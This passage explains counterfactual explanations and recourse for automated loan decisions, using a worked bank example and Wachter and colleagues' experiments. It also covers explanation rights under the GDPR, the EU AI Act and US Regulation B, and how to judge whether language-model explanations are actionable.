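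A system could use the confidence score to choose between the AI's answer and the user's, instead of leaving that choice to the user. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions on the visual puzzles would have been using the AI's answer whenever its two most probable options were more than 10 percentage points apart, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same 20 people made every decision themselves. Nobody has tested this rule on new participants, and people might try less hard if they knew that the software would overrule them. The rule also fails whenever the AI is confidently wrong, because the person can't correct the error.

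## Explanations for contesting or changing a decision

Unlike a loan officer, a loan applicant can't override an AI's advice, but can argue that the decision was wrong, or change something and apply again. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) treats helping people do each of these as a separate aim of an explanation, in addition to helping them understand the decision.

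Contesting a decision and changing it require different information. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know which facts the bank used, whether they are correct, and whether the bank should have used them. To get a different result next time, the applicant needs a step they can take and some assurance that it will be enough. "Your postcode is flagged" is a good basis for an objection but poor advice, since few people would move house to get a loan. "An income of 50,000 would have secured the loan" gives the applicant a target but little to object to. Researchers use the term "recourse" for a change within a person's power that would reverse the decision.

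### Finding the nearest successful application

Many changes to an application could turn a refusal into an approval. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest one, using this formula:

best x′ = arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is an altered version of it, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered version, and y′ is the score the applicant wants. The first term penalizes missing that score. The second, d, penalizes large changes by measuring the distance between the real and altered data. The number λ sets the weight of the first penalty, and the software raises it until the score is close enough to the target. The search starts from several random points and keeps the best result, and the other results can serve as alternative explanations.

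The refused applicant has a score of −1 and needs 3. Three changes reach it exactly:

- an unflagged postcode: 6 − 3 − 0 = 3
- an income of 50,000: 10 − 3 − 4 = 3
- no missed payment and an income of 35,000: 7 − 0 − 4 = 3

The first term of the formula is zero for all three, so their ranking depends only on the distance. To calculate it, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the typical gap between an applicant's value and the median value, so a rise of 10,000 in income adds less to the distance when incomes vary widely.

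This method does not work for the postcode. Only a quarter of the bank's applicants live in flagged areas, so the median absolute deviation is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The bank has to decide how large a change of postcode counts as. The table shows the distances under three possible scales.

| What counts as one unit of distance | Other postcode | Income of 50,000 | No missed payment, income of 35,000 |
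|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of income, one missed payment, or one change of postcode | **1** | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same, but 40,000 of income | 1 | **0.5** | 1.125 |
| As in the first row, but a change of postcode counts as three units | 3 | 2 | **1.5** |

Each scale makes a different explanation the nearest one, and the bank's formula doesn't show which scale is right. The third row seems closest to how an applicant would see it, because moving house is a big change, but another applicant might find it easier to move than to earn more.

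The result also depends on how the formula combines the changes. Squaring them before adding favours many small changes over one large one. On the first scale, and with fractions allowed, the nearest solution would be to earn about 2,800 more, have 0.4 fewer missed payments and move 55% of the way out of a flagged postcode. Adding the changes without squaring tends to give a solution that alters only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to read.

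Wachter and colleagues had similar trouble with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then calculated what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When they measured distance by squared changes in the raw numbers, the method proposed a grade average of 8.4, although grade averages normally stop at about 4. With the recommended distance, it kept the grade average at 2.7 and proposed an exam score of 34.9.

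### Impossible and unfair changes

The same experiment produced advice that nobody could follow. Two of the five students were recorded as black, and for both of them the method proposed changing their race to white and raising their exam score, in one case from 28.0 to 33.5.

This is useless as advice, but it would give the student strong grounds for a complaint because it shows that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues caution that such a dependence alone does not prove illegal discrimination. Still, a developer who made the advice more sensible by stopping the software from changing race would also remove the evidence. It would be better to run the search twice, once with every feature free to change and once with only those the person can alter.

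Other changes are possible but unfair to demand. The applicant could move out of the flagged area, but they may reasonably think that the bank should drop the penalty instead. Nobody can undo the missed payment, but the applicant can wait for it to disappear from the bank's records or, if it never happened, ask the bank to correct them.

When several explanations are true, the bank can choose which ones to disclose. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set, chosen partly by what they are able to change. They also see an advantage for companies, which can explain a decision this way without revealing how the model works, and so protect trade secrets and prevent people from gaming the system. But this also makes it easy to hide an embarrassing factor. The bank could tell every applicant in a flagged area what income they needed without any of them learning about the penalty.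 An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs a list of all the facts the bank used, no matter how many counterfactuals it supplies.

### Changing a feature and acting in the world

The formula changes some entries in the applicant's data and holds the rest fixed, but people's actions rarely change only those entries. Suppose the applicant moves to an unflagged postcode, following one of the explanations, and has to take a new job there that pays 25,000. The score is now 5 − 3 = 2, and the bank refuses again. If the applicant instead moved to another city for a job that paid 50,000, and the new postcode was also unflagged, the score would be 7, far more than the applicant needed.

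Wachter and colleagues also tried their method on a model that estimated diabetes risk from eight facts, including a woman's age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. For one woman, the method found that a serum insulin level of 154.3 would give a risk score of 0.51. A patient can only change her insulin level indirectly, such as through diet or a drug, and either might also alter her weight and blood sugar. To predict the new risk score, a doctor would need to know how the treatment affects all of these measurements.

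The method does not represent such effects. Wachter and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an accurate causal model is very hard to build and to explain to the public. They add that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records, and that such mistakes can sensibly be treated as independent. If a clerk types the wrong income, for example, the applicant's postcode stays the same. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but it doesn't apply to recourse, where the applicant has to act and the side effects of acting matter.

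A more serious error is to change something that only accompanies the real cause, which can happen even when the explanation fits all the existing data. For example, the false explanation that the bank penalises renting fitted every decision because renting and flagged postcodes always went together. An applicant who believed it might buy a home in the same street, but the score would still be −1 because the postcode would still be flagged.

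Changing a feature also does not necessarily change what the lender cares about. An applicant who gives a relative's address in an unflagged area would get the loan but be no more likely to repay it. If many people did this, the postcode would become a worse guide to repayment, and the lender would have a reason to change its model.

Changes to the model can make earlier advice worthless. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual shows how to get a better result under the current model. Suppose the applicant spends a year reaching an income of 50,000, and meanwhile the bank retrains its model and raises the postcode penalty from 4 points to 5. The new score is 10 − 3 − 5 = 2, so the bank refuses again, although its explanation was accurate when it gave it. A bank that wants people to rely on its advice could promise to honour it for a fixed period.

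### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the right to contest a decision and the right to information about it in separate articles. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people access to their own data and, for decisions of this kind, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

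For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The regulation uses the word "explanation" only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble, and in 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that no binding right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), finding a genuine right to an explanation in Article 15.

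The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it said it had weighted certain data about her equally, and it supplied a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false, since it contradicted the actual assessment.

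The EU court ruled that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the actual assessment differed from the score she had received, the company had to explain the difference too. The explanation therefore had to describe the calculation the company really used to make the decision, in a way the customer could follow. The court said that merely sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail would not be enough, and it did not accept a system's complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation.

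The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly what a counterfactual does. But the explanation must also let her understand which of her data the company used. If our invented bank told the applicant only what income would have secured the loan, that would probably not be enough, because they would not learn that the bank had used their postcode.

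It is less clear how a customer could check that an explanation is faithful. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The customer could have used these to test the company's account. The EU court did not make the list a general requirement. People can use their right of access to check that the data about them are correct, but a company can still misdescribe the calculation that uses those data.

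Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets allowed it to say no more. The EU court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much to disclose. A country may not settle the question in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This process also helps the customer because somebody independent sees material that could expose a false explanation.

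### The AI Act and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives another right to people significantly and adversely affected by a decision that an organisation based on the output of a high-risk AI system. They can ask for "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, points out that this covers decisions in which a person took part, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns solely automated ones. A bank could therefore not avoid Article 86 by having a loan officer approve each refusal.

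"Clear and meaningful" mainly requires that an explanation be understandable. The article also implies some faithfulness, because an account of the wrong factors would not describe the main elements of the decision. But "main" allows omissions, and the phrase gives no method for deciding which elements qualify. The bank would name the postcode first if it ranked the elements by Shapley value, but might name it last if it ranked them by how easily the applicant could change them.

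Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. The European Union amended the act in July 2026 but left both that date and Article 86 unchanged. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the amendment postponed particular obligations rather than the whole act. However, the postponed parts include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification. For the uses on the act's main list, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, the classification rules apply only from 2 December 2027.

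A refused loan applicant therefore probably could not enforce Article 86 before then. Even afterwards, the act will generally cover a system already in use only if its design changes significantly. If a bank introduced its model in 2026 and never substantially redesigned it, Article 86 might never apply, although the GDPR would still cover any solely automated refusals. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the amendment sets a final compliance deadline of 2 August 2030.

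### Principal reasons in the United States

US lenders have a narrower but more concrete duty. When they refuse credit, federal Regulation B requires them to notify the applicant, and the statement of reasons must be specific and give the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. Lenders usually choose up to four reasons from a standard list, such as credit card balances that are too high relative to their limits. The duty doesn't depend on an AI-specific law and remains part of the federal regulations.

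This rule also requires the notice to identify the principal reasons accurately. "You missed a payment" would be specific and easy to understand, but it would not meet the rule if the missed payment was a minor factor and the lender left out the ones that mattered most. Shanklin and colleagues' comparison of explanation methods showed that this requirement is difficult to meet because "principal" has several reasonable meanings, and different calculations can put different reasons on the list.

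The notice is better suited to contesting a decision than to changing it. If the bank cites the applicant's postcode as a reason, the applicant can ask why it matters, and if the bank cites a missed payment that never happened, they can dispute the record. But an applicant told only "income too low" can't know whether to aim for 35,000 or 50,000. A counterfactual would give them a figure, but neither the US rule nor the two European rights specifically require the lender to offer one.

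### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers judge language models' explanations by their "actionability", meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act effectively. A model's explanation of its own output may sound convincing and match a person's expectations without helping that person do anything. Researchers applying this standard to a bank's chatbot would check whether its explanations helped people who were refused a loan find errors, make a sound objection or qualify for one.

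Herrewijnen and colleagues add that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". For example, if the bank's chatbot attributed the refusal only to the missed payment, the applicant could clear their record and still be refused. A researcher who only counted how many people acted on the explanation would record this as a success.

A faithful explanation may not be actionable, because it is too technical for the person to use or identifies something they can't change. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore regard actionability as an addition to faithfulness, not a replacement for it.

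The condition needs to specify that a faithful explanation correctly predicts how the decision would respond to the particular action the applicant is considering, whether or not it matches the model's internal computation. An applicant can safely act on "the postcode takes off 4 points" even if the bank's software looks up the result in a table and subtracts nothing. The claim about renting is unsafe to act on, although it predicts every existing decision.

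The proposal is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's suggestions. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to examine. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses while the doctor decides. They say the value of such an argument doesn't depend on its revealing how the model reached a conclusion. If so, a doctor who can check the evidence can safely use the argument even if it isn't faithful to the model's reasoning. Requiring faithfulness seems right for people who want to contest or reverse a decision that a model has already made, but too strict for people who are still making their own decision.

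For the first group, Herrewijnen and colleagues' most useful suggestion is to have a language model only put into words what another method has calculated, much as in Martens's XAIstories. They would add a fixed format and a check on the result. They warn that in high-stakes decisions, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than no explanation.

They report no experiments of their own but outline some. One would have people without technical training interpret explanations, identify likely errors, and decide when to trust a system or ask for human review. Another would compare people's decisions with and without explanations, measuring accuracy, time, workload, and whether people override good advice.

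Recourse allows a more direct test than either of these. Researchers could change the applicant's data as the explanation advises and run the model again. That would catch the chatbot's mistake about the missed payment in seconds. To find out whether the advice works in practice, they would have to follow real applicants until they reapplied, and record whether each had managed to make the change, what else had changed in their lives, and whether the bank was still using the same model.
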